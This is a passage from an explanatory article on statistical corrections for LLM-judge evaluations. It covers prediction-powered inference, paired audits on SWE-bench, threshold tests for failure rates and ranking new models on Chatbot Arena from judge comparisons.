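| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
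| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's Youden index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Qwen wrongly appeared to be ahead, with high confidence, both when the comparison used raw verdicts and when it assumed the same judge error rates for both systems. Using separate error rates for each system avoided the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

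Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each system and the difference between the two, with intervals. In biology, these figures would have given a developer reason not to trust the comparison. They aren't a guarantee, though, because in mathematics the two indices were not clearly different and shared error rates still produced a false lead.

### Labelling a sample from each system

The last row of the table uses a method that doesn't reuse error rates. In its basic form, prediction-powered inference takes a random sample of each system's outputs, has people label them, and calculates

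estimate = judged rate on all outputs + (human rate − judged rate) on the sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 59.75% of all the new system's responses. On the labelled sample it accepts 60%, while people accept 46%, a difference of 14 points. Subtracting this from 59.75% gives an estimate of 45.75%, close to the true 45%. The reason for the judge's mistakes doesn't matter, as long as the sample is random. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the labels poorly. Fiedler used this version, and in biology the estimate had the right sign but was too large, so PPI++ doesn't fully correct for a very poor judge.

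Li tested how much a judge would reduce the labelling needed in a paired audit, which checks two versions of a system on the same randomly chosen tasks. Li simulated the audits, using SWE-bench test results in place of human labels. With 80 tasks, using a judge narrowed the 95% interval for the difference between versions from 14.9 points to 14.2, a reduction of about 5%. On web-agent runs from *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, the reduction was 13%.

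The saving depends on the correlation ρ between two quantities measured on each task: the difference between the versions according to the judge, and the difference according to the labels. At best, the judge makes each label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. The median ρ on SWE-bench was 0.21, which makes 80 labelled tasks worth about 84. It is low because successive versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where they differ provide information about which is better, and the judges were less accurate on those.

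Even with a better judge, a small benchmark can't reliably detect a small difference between two systems. Suppose two versions get different results on 25% of tasks and their true success rates differ by 5 points. Li calculates that a developer would need about 778 labelled tasks without a judge, or 613 with a judge whose ρ is 0.46, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference on future tasks. Li therefore recommends using judges to choose which comparisons to audit, and labels to decide whether to release.

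Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias can look significant.

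Arawjo's open-source package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections to common significance tests and requires at least 15 human labels. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The coding judges in Li's study had a median squared correlation of about 0.1 on single versions.

### Testing one system or ranking a new one

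Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether a system's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into the share of outputs that an imperfect judge would flag. They define a true positive as a bad output that the judge flags, the reverse of the usage here. In the terms used here, a system exactly at the limit α would have a flagged share of

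(1 − t) + (t − f)α.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs (t = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (f = 0.2), and the limit on a system's true failure rate is 25%. The judge would flag 27.5% of the outputs of a system exactly at that limit. The method subtracts a safety margin from this figure to allow for uncertainty in the flagged share and in the estimates of t and f. If the judge assesses 10,000 outputs and people label another 100, of which 25 are bad, the margin is about 5.4 points. The system then passes only if the judge flags fewer than 22.1% of its outputs, which means a true failure rate below about 17%. Nearly all of the margin comes from having only 100 human labels.

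The margin limits the chance of passing a system that is over the limit to a chosen level, such as 5%. In exchange, the test fails more systems that are under the limit than prediction-powered methods do. Feng and colleagues accept this because their method shows which kind of error the judge makes. The method beats testing on the human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. The labelled outputs must also represent the system under test, so error rates from an older version could undermine the guarantee.

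A newly released model may have no human labels at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, estimate where such a model would rank in human votes from judges' comparisons alone. They use older models, which both people and judges have compared, to learn how strongly each judge responds to a difference in human preference and how far features such as length bias it. The probability that a judge prefers response i to response j is

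σ[c(θᵢ − θⱼ) + h(xᵢ, xⱼ)],

where σ converts any number into a probability, the θs are the models' scores in human votes, c is the judge's sensitivity to a difference in those scores, and h is the bias due to the responses' features x. On Chatbot Arena, this method estimated the scores of new models more accurately than the competing methods did.

The method assumes that c and h stay the same for the new model. Unlike a correction with fixed error rates, it allows the judge to treat the new model differently, provided that measured features explain the difference. If a new agent's failures are more convincing in a way the features don't capture, the method could go wrong as Li's correction did. More judge comparisons also can't remove the uncertainty from having few human votes on the older models.
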